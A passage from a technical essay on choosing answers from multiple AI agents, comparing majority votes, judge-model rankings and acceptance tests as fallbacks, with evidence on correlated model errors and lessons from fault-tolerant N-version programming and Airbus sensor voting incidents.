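The biased judge votes for the correct answer in both calls that show it first, so it needs to do so in only one of the other two to choose it outright. The probability of that is 1 − 0.8² = 36%. It never chooses the wrong answer outright, so it overtakes the steady judge once a coin flip decides the splits. If a majority vote of the original agents decides the splits instead, the biased judge would need that vote almost twice as often as the steady judge.

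Judges can also contradict themselves when nothing changes at all. Zhang and colleagues gave the official judge of MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, exactly the same input twice with the temperature at zero. It changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks. Its instructions told it to accept numbers within 5% of the correct value, yet it rejected numbers that were 4% off on 100 tasks and accepted numbers that were 6% off on 40. A small difference between two scores from a judge like this is weak evidence that one candidate is better. Scoring the same candidate several times would show how large a difference needs to be before it means anything. (Judges also become less reliable when correct candidates are rare.)

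### Missing verdicts and unreadable answers

Sometimes a test or judge returns no usable result. Zhang and colleagues compared several coding agents that wrote verifiers for Terminal-Bench. When verifiers from an agent called pi gave a verdict, it matched the official result more often than any other agent's did. But they gave no verdict on 67 of 189 candidates, so pi ranked near the bottom overall. In a system with a fallback, those 67 candidates could lead to votes even though pi's verdicts on the rest were relatively accurate.

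Missing verdicts can be hard to notice, depending on how a system records them. Raghavendra and colleagues gave a score of 0 whenever the agent failed to produce a working test file or checklist. All 16 patches for a problem shared one file or checklist, so a single formatting error would give them all a 0, as if they had all failed. Feng and colleagues kept invalid output as a separate category, so they could see that 82% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on one set of questions were unusable. Counting those verdicts as ties would have made the answers look evenly matched.

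Selection can also fail because the candidates are unreadable. Ma, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct but Unselectable*, studied a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, that writes several answers to a question and passes them to a second model to choose from. A correct answer can be lost in the handoff because it is incomplete, because the program can't find the final answer in the text, or because it gives a number when the question asks for a letter.

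On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the candidates included a readable correct answer for 19.2% of questions, but the system chose it for only 5.6% of all questions. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so much of the problem was in reading the answers. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the system scored just under 1% when the program looked for a number and 23.6% when it looked for a letter.

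Ma and colleagues added a step that completes unfinished answers and puts them in the expected format. On GPQA Diamond, this raised accuracy from 5.6% to 19.2%. Part of the gain came from new reasoning, since the model had to finish some of its answers. On MMLU-Pro, the same step raised the share of questions with a correct answer among the candidates from 40.7% to 47.7%, but accuracy fell slightly, from 23.6% to 22.8%. On one question, for example, a majority vote chose A because three of the eight candidates answered A, while one answered F, one gave the correct answer, J, and three contained no readable letter.

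In a separate comparison on GPQA Diamond with newly generated answers, requiring the model to use the right format from the start scored 29.8%, against 23.2% for repairing the answers afterwards. Larger models make fewer formatting mistakes, so the losses are probably smaller in most current systems. But a vote still leaves out any correct answer that the program cannot read because of its format.

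## How accurate is the vote on the cases that reach it?

A fallback vote decides only the cases that the technical assessment could not settle. These tend to be harder than average, and what makes them hard for a test or a judge model to assess often makes them hard for the agents to solve. For example, a vague bug report makes it difficult to write either a good test or a good patch. Because of this *selection effect*, the vote's average accuracy over all cases tends to overstate its accuracy as a fallback.

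As in the first section, the accuracy of the whole system is

*A* = (1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*

where *q* is the fallback rate, and *a* and *b* are the accuracy of the assessment and of the vote on the cases that each decides. The easy mistake is to measure the vote on all cases and use that figure for *b*.

### A worked example

Suppose five agents choose between two answers. In the 70% of cases that are easy, each agent is right with probability 0.9. In the other 30%, which are hard, each is right with probability 0.4, perhaps because the wrong answer looks more natural. The assessment fails to distinguish the two answers in 10% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones.

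| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Accuracy of one agent | 90% | 40% | 75% |
| Accuracy of the vote | 99.1% | 31.7% | 78.9% |
| How often the assessment gets stuck | 10% | 60% | 25% |
| Unseparated cases, as a share of all cases | 7% | 18% | 25% |

Hard cases are 30% of the total but 72% of the cases that reach the vote. The vote's accuracy on those cases is

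*b* = (7 × 99.1% + 18 × 31.7%) / 25 = 50.6%

If the assessment is right on 95% of the cases it decides, the whole system is right 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 50.6% = 83.9% of the time. Someone who used 78.9% for *b* would have predicted 91.0%.

With two possible answers, 50.6% is about as good as tossing a coin, and worse than asking one agent, which would be right on 54% of the unseparated cases. Voting makes an error more likely when Condorcet's competence condition fails, meaning that each agent is more likely to be wrong than right. But on the full set of cases, the vote beats a single agent by 78.9% to 75%. A developer who tested it there would conclude that voting helps, which is false for the only cases on which the system votes. Adding agents would make the vote even less accurate on those cases. With a very large number, the vote would get every easy case right and every hard case wrong,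 and *b* would fall to 7/25, or 28%.

The 50.6% figure overstates how well the vote chooses between candidates, because it includes cases where all five agents gave the same answer and there was only one candidate. Excluding those cases, the vote's accuracy falls to 43.2%.

### When the effect disappears or reverses

The example assumes that the agents err independently within each type of case and that only a case's difficulty affects whether the assessment gets stuck. The size of the effect depends on the numbers, which are invented.

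If the assessment failed at random, for example because a test server crashed on easy and hard cases alike, the effect would disappear and the vote would be right 78.9% of the time. The effect would also disappear if the vote were equally accurate on easy and hard cases.

The vote's average accuracy over all cases will instead understate how good the fallback is if the assessment gets stuck mostly on easy cases, which can happen with software tests. Most agents may write a correct patch for an easy bug, so several different patches pass and the system votes between them. If the assessment in the example got stuck on 60% of the easy cases and 10% of the hard ones, the vote would be right 94.7% of the time.

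*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides some of the closest evidence on real models. Nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators chose. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of all pairs, 90.9% of the 319 pairs where all nine models agreed, and 63.1% of the other 681.

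A fallback would receive only cases from the second group. A real assessment would settle some of those, probably the easier ones, so 63.1% may still be too high an estimate for the rest. It could also be too low for bug fixes, because some of these sentences are ambiguous enough that people disagree about them too, and a bug fix usually has a clearer standard of success.

### Correlated errors

Kohli also estimated that nine independent voters with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time, 22 points better than the real panel. Confusing sentences are harder for all the models, but this shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap when Kohli measured it by how much the human annotators disagreed (13.5% with a finer measure). All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, where independence would predict less than one, and on 29 of those they all gave the same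 wrong label.

A formula from survey statistics turns this correlation into an effective number of independent votes. With *k* voters and an average correlation *φ* between the errors of each pair, it is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

The average correlation in the panel was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation would never raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

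The agents in the worked example have the same problem in a milder form. Their errors are independent within each type of case, but they all tend to fail on the hard cases, so their errors have a correlation of 0.28 over the full set. By the same formula, the five agents count as about 2.4 independent votes. A majority vote of five independent agents, each right 75% of the time, would be right 89.6% of the time instead of 78.9%.

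#### Do models from different companies help?

Using models from different companies seems to help only a little. In Kohli's panel, models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different companies, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection between them, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to agree more in their errors, so this problem may not go away as models improve.

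Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lowering the correlation can have so little effect. If two models are wrong with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then

P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two models are each wrong 20% of the time, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the chance that both are wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing each model's error rate to 15% lowers that chance to 6.8%. A more independent model is therefore a poor choice if it is also noticeably less accurate.

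Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations by testing 15 models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's judgment from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

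Combining different models helps when they are about equally accurate. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) compared three different models of similar accuracy with three answers from the best single model, and the mixed group was 2.7 points more accurate on average. When Chen formed every possible group of three from 15 models, without matching their accuracy, the groups' votes on a hard benchmark were on average 10 points less accurate than their best member, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. A developer needs questions with known answers to find out which model is best.

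#### When every model is wrong

Correlations between pairs can also hide how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half the questions and every pair's errors are uncorrelated. There are at least two ways for this to happen:

- A quarter of the questions defeat no model, and each of the three possible pairs fails together on another quarter. The three are never all wrong at once.
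- A quarter of the questions defeat all three models, and each model fails alone on another quarter.

Anyone who looked only at pairs would see no difference. Chen shows that the same ambiguity exists for any group of three or more, and measures the rate of total failure directly.

| Task | Models | Questions that every model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 17 of 330 (5.2%) |
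| Difficult programming problems | 18 | 5 of 63 (7.9%) |
| Graduate-level science, in the model's own words | the pool common to both formats | 10 of 79 (12.7%) |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 |

The counts are small, so the percentages are rough. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the weakness is not limited to old systems. The last two rows differ largely because of the question format. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model will usually pick the right answer, if only by luck. Most agent work, including writing patches, is more like the free-response version.

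A vote can't choose the correct answer if no agent gave it, and such cases are likely to be more common among those that reach the vote than among all cases. Suppose every agent is wrong on 5% of all cases, every one of these cases reaches the vote, and the fallback rate is 25%. Then a fifth of the votes have no correct candidate, and the vote's accuracy, *b*, can't exceed 80% however the system counts the votes. The system could avoid an error in those cases only by responding in another way, such as abstaining.

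#### When the wrong answers are identical

A vote is much more accurate when agents make different mistakes than when they make the same one. Li and Li (2026), in *From Discovery to Decision*, calculate the difference for a system that calls a model 16 times, where each call gives the correct answer with probability 0.3, no usable answer with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer with probability 0.6. If all the wrong calls give the same answer, the vote is right 7.4% of the time. If the errors are spread evenly over 32 possible wrong answers, it is right 88.7% of the time (counting ties as losses).

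Real errors are often closer to the first case. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions about law. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of them. Checking the models' confidence may not expose these shared mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT and Claude models were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared, though the study used only 46 questions.

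Collecting more votes doesn't make the majority vote much more accurate. Li and Li analyzed thousands of stored answers that Llama-3-70B, a 2024 model, gave to mathematics problems. Increasing the number of votes from 16 to 1,024 raised the share of attempts in which at least one vote was correct from 80.0% to 95.2%, but the accuracy of the majority vote stayed near 60%. The extra votes mostly repeated whichever answer the model already favored.

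Varying how the problem is presented to the agents can make the vote more accurate. In one test, Li and Li asked a model to sort 16 words and shuffled the words before each call. The accuracy of a single call barely changed, but the accuracy of the vote rose from 57.4% to 78.5% because the model repeated the same wrong answer less often. The benefit did not carry over reliably to other tasks. On 768 new multiple-choice questions, shuffling the options changed the vote's accuracy by only 0.26 points, well within chance.

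### Combining votes with a judge's ranking

So far, the vote alone has decided the answer when the assessment couldn't. But a judge model's assessment may still contain some useful information about the candidates even when it doesn't identify a clear winner. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how useful this information is.

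The experiment used 16,278 questions from five reasoning benchmarks. The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash attempted each question repeatedly, usually 16 times and up to 128 times on hard questions. Five pools of eight candidates were drawn from each question's attempts, for a total of 81,390 pools. The same model then judged each pool by reading the eight explanations in shuffled order, without their final answers, and ranking them from best to worst. Every rule for choosing an answer was applied to the same pools and rankings, so any difference in accuracy came from the rule.

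| How the system chose | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One attempt at random | 42.53% |
| Majority vote | 63.82% |
| The judge's first choice | 69.04% |
| Votes weighted by the judge's ranking | 70.82–70.95% |

In the last method, a candidate's vote counts for more the higher the judge ranks it. One version squares the numbers from 8 down to 1, so the top candidate gets 64 points, the second 49, then 36, 25, 16, 9, 4 and 1. The system adds up the points for each answer. Suppose the judge's favorite says C, the candidates ranked second, third and fifth say A, and the other four say B:

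- A plain vote picks B, with four votes.
- The judge alone picks C.
- The weighted vote picks A, with 49 + 36 + 16 = 101 points, against 64 for C and 39 for B.

The range in the table covers versions that raise the numbers to the second, third or fourth power, so the exact choice hardly mattered.

#### Where the judge does better, and where the vote does

Ji and colleagues then sorted the questions by the share of all attempts that were correct.

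| Share of attempts that were correct | The judge's first choice compared with the vote |
|---|---|
| Above 0 but below 12.5% | 6.02 points better |
| 12.5% to 62.5% | 7.87 points better |
| Above 62.5% but below 100% | 3.22 points worse |

When most attempts are correct, the vote is already reliable, and the judge sometimes causes the system to reject a correct answer. The judge can improve on the vote when correct attempts are in the minority, since the vote usually fails in those cases.

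However, the judge did worse than guessing on the hardest questions, those with the fewest correct attempts. Ji and colleagues measured how often it ranked a correct candidate above an incorrect one from the same pool, where guessing would give 50%. The judge improved steeply as correct attempts became more common, and reached half of its eventual advantage over guessing when about 15% of attempts were correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions, it reached that halfway point at 29% for multiple-choice questions and 37% for open ones.

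A judge this poor can still beat the vote on questions where fewer than 12.5% of attempts were correct, because a plain vote almost never picks an answer that rare and the judge occasionally does. The judge did worse than guessing only in the lowest part of that range.

The judge did worse on questions that the model had usually got wrong, even in a separate test where every pool had exactly two correct candidates and six incorrect ones. The number of wrong answers it saw therefore does not fully explain its weakness. This supports the main assumption of the worked example, that questions that are hard for the agents are also hard for the judge. Using the same model in both roles may strengthen the link, but it also appeared when a different model, Mimo v2.5, ranked DeepSeek's answers.

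The judge's advantage also depended on the number of candidates. Its first choice beat the vote by 13.5 points when there were two candidates, but there was no clear difference with 14 or 16. Changing how the system broke ties moved accuracy by less than half a point, so ties do not explain the gap. In small pools, often only one candidate gives the correct answer. This matters for systems that discard most candidates before voting, because they have few answers left to count.

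How the model generated its answers mattered even more. With Mimo's reasoning mode off, a vote over 16 answers was right 20.3% of the time, and DeepSeek's first choice was right 57.7% of the time. With reasoning on, the vote was right 61.8% of the time and DeepSeek's first choice 64.8%. A developer can't reuse an estimate of *b* from a system with different models or settings.

Discussion between the agents did little to make up for the lack of a better way to choose an answer. In an experiment with medical questions, five agents read each other's answers and revised their own before a judge chose the final answer. When the most common first answer was wrong but at least one agent had started with the right one, the system still returned that wrong answer 73% of the time.

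These results don't measure *b* directly, because the judge had to rank all eight candidates and could not declare a tie, so there were no unseparated cases. Still, they are evidence against a fallback that discards the judge's ranking when the top two candidates are close. On the same candidates, weighting the votes by the judge's ranking scored about seven points higher than a plain vote.

### Asking a judge when the vote can no longer recover

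Li and Li reversed the order, calling in a judge after the vote had gone wrong. They collected votes one at a time, up to a fixed limit. If the correct answer has one vote, a wrong answer has five, and only three votes remain, the correct answer can't win even if it gets all three.

The experiment tested five small models on 200 multiple-choice questions, with two runs of 16 calls for each model on each question, and stopped each run after 12 calls. In 268 of the 2,000 runs, the correct answer had appeared by then but could no longer win the vote. The judge then read the question and one explanation for each different answer. It did not see the vote counts and was told that every candidate might be wrong. It could also choose an option that no call had returned.

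When the small models judged their own candidates, they chose the correct answer in 34.23% of these runs, where the vote would have scored zero. A fairer baseline is the same models' accuracy when they answered the question directly, without seeing any candidates, which was 14.83%. Reading the candidates more than doubled their accuracy, although for one of the five models the gain was too small to be sure of.

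A larger judge, Qwen3.5-27B, chose correctly in 75.72% of the runs, but it could answer 70.36% of these questions without seeing the candidates. Most of its success therefore came from being a stronger model. Seeing the candidates added 5.36 points, and the error range around that gain extends almost to zero.

The judges also rejected some correct answers. Of the 819 runs in which the correct answer was leading after 12 calls, the small models picked something else in 29.17% and the larger judge did so in 16.92%. Over all 2,000 runs, using the small models as judges was 0.05 points better than collecting the four remaining votes, which is no measurable difference. The larger judge was 32.5 points better, but a system with access to that model could have asked it the question directly.

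A judge is therefore most useful if the system calls it only when the vote would pick a wrong answer. Li and Li identified those runs using the answer key, which a running system doesn't have. It can detect only that one answer is ahead, and a large lead looks the same whether the agents are right or have all made the same mistake.

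## What did fault-tolerant software teach about combining tests and votes?

In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers argued about whether to test first or vote first. They wanted software for aircraft and other dangerous machinery to keep working despite bugs, so they had several teams write separate programs for the same job. The idea came from hardware, where a spare part helps because parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that redundancy doesn't automatically help software in the same way. A bug is a design error, and separate programmers may make the same one.

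### Four designs

Suppose three teams each write a program that calculates how many metres a train needs to stop. At the current speed, the correct answer is 530. The engineers also have an *acceptance test*, a check that passes or rejects a program's output. Vouk and McAllister (1991), in *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance*, compare four ways to use these parts:

- *N-version programming* runs all three programs and takes a vote on their outputs.
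- A *recovery block* runs one program and tests its output. If the output fails, it runs the next program, and so on until an output passes.
- A *consensus recovery block* votes first. If there isn't enough agreement, it tests the outputs one at a time, like a recovery block.
- *Acceptance voting* tests all three outputs and votes among the ones that pass.

| Outputs and test result | N-version programming | Recovery block | Consensus recovery block | Acceptance voting |
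|---|---|---|---|---|
| 412, 412, 530; the test passes only 530 | 412 | 530 | 412 | 530 |
| 530, 530, 412; the test wrongly passes only 412 | 530 | 412 | 530 | 412 |
| 412, 498, 530; the test passes only 530 | no answer | 530 | 530 | 530 |

In the top row, two programs make the same mistake, and the consensus recovery block returns their wrong answer because it never runs the test. In the middle row, the test is faulty, and acceptance voting throws out two correct outputs before it counts any votes. A system is therefore vulnerable to shared mistakes if it votes first and to bad tests if it tests first.

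Most AI systems that choose between patches test them first. Agentless and Passerine are close to acceptance voting. Debate systems that call a judge when the agents can't agree are closer to a consensus recovery block. The pseudocode for the Hierarchical Adaptive Consensus Network fits neither pattern, because it votes only after every candidate has failed the checks. Acceptance voting would return no answer at that point.

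### The argument for voting first

In *Fault-Tolerant Software Reliability Modeling*, Scott, Gault and McAllister (1987) built mathematical models of N-version programming, recovery blocks and consensus recovery blocks, and concluded that the consensus recovery block was the most reliable. Their argument assumes that the programs fail independently. It also treats agreement as proof of correctness, as McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987) point out in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*.

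If wrong outputs never match, any two matching outputs must be right. Voting first therefore carries no risk, and the test, which can make mistakes, is needed only when no two outputs match.

For example, suppose each program is right 80% of the time, and the test rejects 10% of correct outputs and accepts 10% of incorrect ones.

- At least two programs are right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of cases, and the vote settles these.
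- Exactly one program is right in 3 × 0.8 × 0.2² = 9.6% of cases. The test picks out its output with probability 0.9, 0.81 or 0.729, depending on whether it comes first, second or third. The average is 0.813.
- The consensus recovery block is therefore right in 89.6% + 9.6% × 0.813 = 97.4% of cases.

The same method gives the other figures in this table. Acceptance voting here needs a majority of the outputs that pass.

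| | Test wrong 10% of the time, wrong outputs never match | Test wrong 30% of the time, wrong outputs never match | Test wrong 10% of the time, wrong outputs always match |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-version programming | 89.6% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| Recovery block | 95.6% | 85.4% | 95.6% |
| Consensus recovery block | 97.4% | 94.5% | 89.6% |
| Acceptance voting | 95.5% | 83.2% | 95.5% |

With the weaker test, both designs that rely on it from the start do worse than a plain vote. The consensus recovery block loses only three points.

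The last column describes a problem with only two possible outputs, such as yes and no, so all wrong answers are the same. Three programs then always produce a majority, which means the consensus recovery block never uses its test and is no better than a plain vote. Vouk and McAllister explain that Athavale, a student at their university, developed acceptance voting for situations like this.

Wrong answers can match even when many outputs are possible. McAllister and colleagues note that if one wrong output is much more common than the others, the system behaves as if it had only a few possible outputs. Language models often give the same wrong answers, so an AI system may be closer to the last column than to the first.

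### The 20-version experiment

Scott and colleagues' argument still had to be tested on real programs with shared errors. A NASA-led project had produced 20 versions of an aircraft control program at four universities. Kim, Vouk and McAllister report in *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting* that the versions ranged from 2,000 to 5,000 lines of code. Vouk and McAllister used the versions from before the final round of testing, so that plenty of bugs remained. The best failed on less than 1% of inputs and the worst on more than 60%.

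They formed groups of three, five and seven programs, ran each design on 500 random inputs, and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program. Their acceptance test was another of the 20 programs, and an output presumably passed if it matched that program's answer.

The programs shared many errors. In one set of 17, eight programs gave the same wrong answer 15 times in 500 runs. Five of the 20 had identical failure rates, 58% on one set of inputs and 59% on another, which suggests they shared a bug.

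Even so, the consensus recovery block was usually the most reliable design. It beat N-version programming and generally matched or beat a recovery block, especially when the acceptance test was mediocre. Vouk and McAllister call it "surprisingly robust" to correlated failures. One likely reason is that the programs produced real numbers, so programs with different bugs seldom agreed on a wrong answer.

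Acceptance voting was generally less reliable than the consensus recovery block, and its results depended heavily on the test. It did better when the outputs fell into only a few groups and the test was very good. In one such comparison, the test program was right 99.6% of the time, so a developer could have used that program alone instead of voting.

#### Majority or plurality

The voting rule also made a large difference. In one group of five programs, a majority was correct on only 285 of the 500 inputs. Taking the most common output when there was no majority gave 181 more correct answers, and breaking ties at random gave another nine, which raised the share of correct answers from 57% to 95%.

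A plurality rule can make a consensus recovery block worse. Suppose two of five programs share a wrong answer and the other three give different outputs from one another. A plurality rule returns the wrong answer, while a strict majority rule finds no winner, so the acceptance test runs and may find the right one. AI systems usually count a plurality as a win, so a system that votes first would often skip the test when agreement is weak.

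#### Giving better programs more weight

When the programs in a group differed widely in reliability, the best program alone beat every design. Kim and colleagues tried to fix this with *maximum likelihood voting*, which uses each program's track record to calculate which answer is most likely to be correct.

Suppose program A is right 95% of the time, B and C are each right 60% of the time, and B and C agree against A. If there are only two possible outputs, the two explanations compare as follows:

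- A is right and the others are wrong: 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152
- B and C are right and A is wrong: 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018

A's answer is about eight times as likely, although it has only one vote. If there are ten possible outputs and errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, B and C are unlikely to give the same wrong answer by chance. The figures become 0.0019 for A and 0.0020 for B and C, so the majority's answer is slightly more likely. The value of agreement therefore depends on how likely wrong answers are to match.

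This method outperformed N-version programming, recovery blocks and consensus recovery blocks on the NASA programs. But it needs a record of how often each program was right, and the Hierarchical Adaptive Consensus Network's reliability records don't provide that.

### The 27-version experiment

The NASA programs were deliberately full of bugs, so they don't show whether good programs also fail together. Knight and Leveson published the best-known experiment on that question in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working separately from the same specification, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

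Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if they failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs. The test statistic was 100.51, and a value of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

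Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which gives a different result in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Every shared fault the researchers examined appeared in programs from both universities, so these faults did not come from one set of lecturers.

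About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to the same mistake. They also suggest that compilers and tests may catch the unusual mistakes and miss the common ones. If so, testing before a vote improves each candidate but mainly removes errors that the vote could have corrected.

Voting still reduced failures roughly 17-fold, from about 700 per million inputs for a single program to about 40 for a group of three. If the errors had been independent, with the same individual failure rates, the average group of three would have failed about once per million inputs, a reduction of several hundred-fold.

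### What the defenders of N-version programming objected to

The main critics were Algirdas Avižienis, a pioneer of N-version programming at UCLA, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics said their own experiments had given different results. In one at UCLA, the team removed 82 faults before accepting the programs and found only one identical pair among them. Knight and Leveson replied that this counts faults in the code, while a vote depends on which programs fail on the same input. Different faults can cause failures on the same input, and there was no evidence that the UCLA team had tested for independence.

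Critics also complained that the students had used a casual process and that 200 tests were too few. The reply pointed out that the programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The students had also done their own testing before the 200 tests, and nobody had shown that more testing removes shared faults.

The critics also thought the problem was too small to allow much variety, since its specification was 6 pages long, compared with 64 pages for UCLA's. Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA specification was longer because it told programmers which algorithms and variables to use, which would make the programs more alike.

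Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected to how Knight and Leveson defined failure. If a majority of programs fail but all give different outputs, the system returns no answer, and Joseph argued that only a wrong answer should count as a failure. Knight and Leveson replied that, by this definition, a program that crashed every time would be perfectly reliable.

Joseph had a point, because the two outcomes can have very different consequences. *Dependability Modeling and Evaluation of Software Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat and colleagues, 1990) calls a failure benign if the system detects the problem and returns nothing, and catastrophic if it returns a wrong result. A Swedish railway system ran two programs and turned the signals red whenever their outputs differed. Stopping the trains is safe, but a plane in flight has no equivalent safe response.

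None of these objections justifies the assumption of independence. A later study of the 20 NASA programs, which the teams had developed with methods close to UCLA's, also rejected it. John Kelly, one of the critics, was part of that study.

Both experiments used small programs, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had tested. They claimed only that calculations that assume versions fail independently can greatly overstate the reliability of N-version programming, not that the method fails. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that no experiment could confirm this independence for systems that must almost never fail.

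### When two frozen sensors outvoted a working one

Hardware can have the same problem when one cause affects several parts. On 5 November 2014, an Airbus A321 with 109 people aboard was climbing after take-off from Bilbao, Spain. Three sensors measured its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. If that angle gets too large, the plane stalls, so the flight computers push the nose down when the angle nears the limit.

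According to the *Interim Report* (2015) from BFU, Germany's air accident investigators, sensors 1 and 2 froze within about a minute of each other, at nearly the same angle. As the plane sped up, the limit fell below the frozen reading. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the computers reacted as if the plane were about to stall and pushed the nose down. The plane lost about 4,000 feet before the captain stopped the descent and then had to keep pulling back on the stick to stay level.

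The computers compare each sensor with the average of all three and reject one that is too far away. When two readings match and the third differs, the third is always twice as far from the average as the other two. If the frozen sensors read 4.5 degrees and the working one reads 1.5, the average is 3.5, so the frozen readings are off by 1 degree and the correct reading by 2. The computers rejected sensor 3, the only one still working.

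The vote didn't start the dive. The computers use only sensors 1 and 2 while both are available, and they rejected sensor 3 about a minute after the nose went down. But the rejection made the problem harder to diagnose, because it produced a fault message that named sensor 3. Technicians on the ground suggested switching off the unit that processed that sensor's data, and the crew tried this, but nothing changed. The technicians later realised that the other two sensors might be frozen. The crew then switched off unit 2, which disabled the stall protection, and the plane flew normally again.

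A fatal accident six years earlier looks similar, but the evidence that the computers outvoted a correct sensor is weaker. An Airbus A320 crashed off Perpignan, France, in November 2008, killing all seven people aboard. *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, by the French investigators (BEA), states that sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving and that the crew lost control while checking the stall protection. According to the official findings quoted in *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright, 2016), the two blocked sensors disabled the protection without any warning to the crew, and sensor 3 was working when the stall alarm sounded. The quoted findings do not state that the computers rejected sensor 3.

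### What carries over to language-model agents

N-version programming used to be expensive because each extra version cost about as much as the first. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with them. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the missile experiment with AI instead of students. They used 23 models in five agent systems and asked for programs in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests.

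The errors were correlated again. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if errors were independent. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from different companies' models.

Ron and colleagues then took a majority vote within every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful strategy.

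Most of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each. Voting helped much less with the shared mistake. Eighteen programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times. At least two of them appear in 5,406 of the possible groups of three, which is close to the 5,452 groups that had any failures. No group failed more than 419 times. The simplest explanation is that nearly all of the 18 had the same fault, and that the vote went wrong whenever a group included at least two of them. If so, a single program had a 38% chance of containing the fault, and a group of three had a 31% chance of being outvoted by it.

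The entry tests weren't much help either. If a fault shows up on 419 inputs in a million, 200 random tests have only about an 8% chance of catching it. A few tests aimed at the circle calculation would probably have helped more than extra random tests or extra votes.

N-version programming also differs from choosing a patch in that it keeps all its programs running and votes on every output. If three programs each have a different rare bug, the other two outvote whichever one fails, every time. A repair system such as Agentless votes once, keeps one patch and discards the rest. Any bug in the winning patch stays in the code, so the drop from 387 failures to 131 doesn't predict how much a vote between patches would help.

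Knight and Leveson's programs came from 27 different people, and Ron and colleagues' came from 23 different models. But an agent system often runs one model several times with the same instructions, so its candidate solutions aren't developed separately. Ron and colleagues generated only one program for each combination of model, agent system and language, so they did not measure how similar repeated attempts by one agent would be.

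The acceptance test may not be separate from the programs it checks, either. Arlat and colleagues distinguish faults that several programs share from faults that a program shares with its acceptance test. Agentless can have both kinds of fault, because one model writes its patches and its reproduction tests. Neither acceptance voting nor a consensus recovery block would catch a mistake that the patches and the test have in common.

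## Does adding a fallback make a system more reliable?

Fault-tolerant software relied on spare programs that all did the same job. A fallback instead adds a different method, usually a worse one, and engineers who run large computer systems disagree about whether that helps. AWS rates the risk of not planning for graceful degradation as high, but says on the same page that "fallback strategies should be avoided" in general.

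### The case for a fallback

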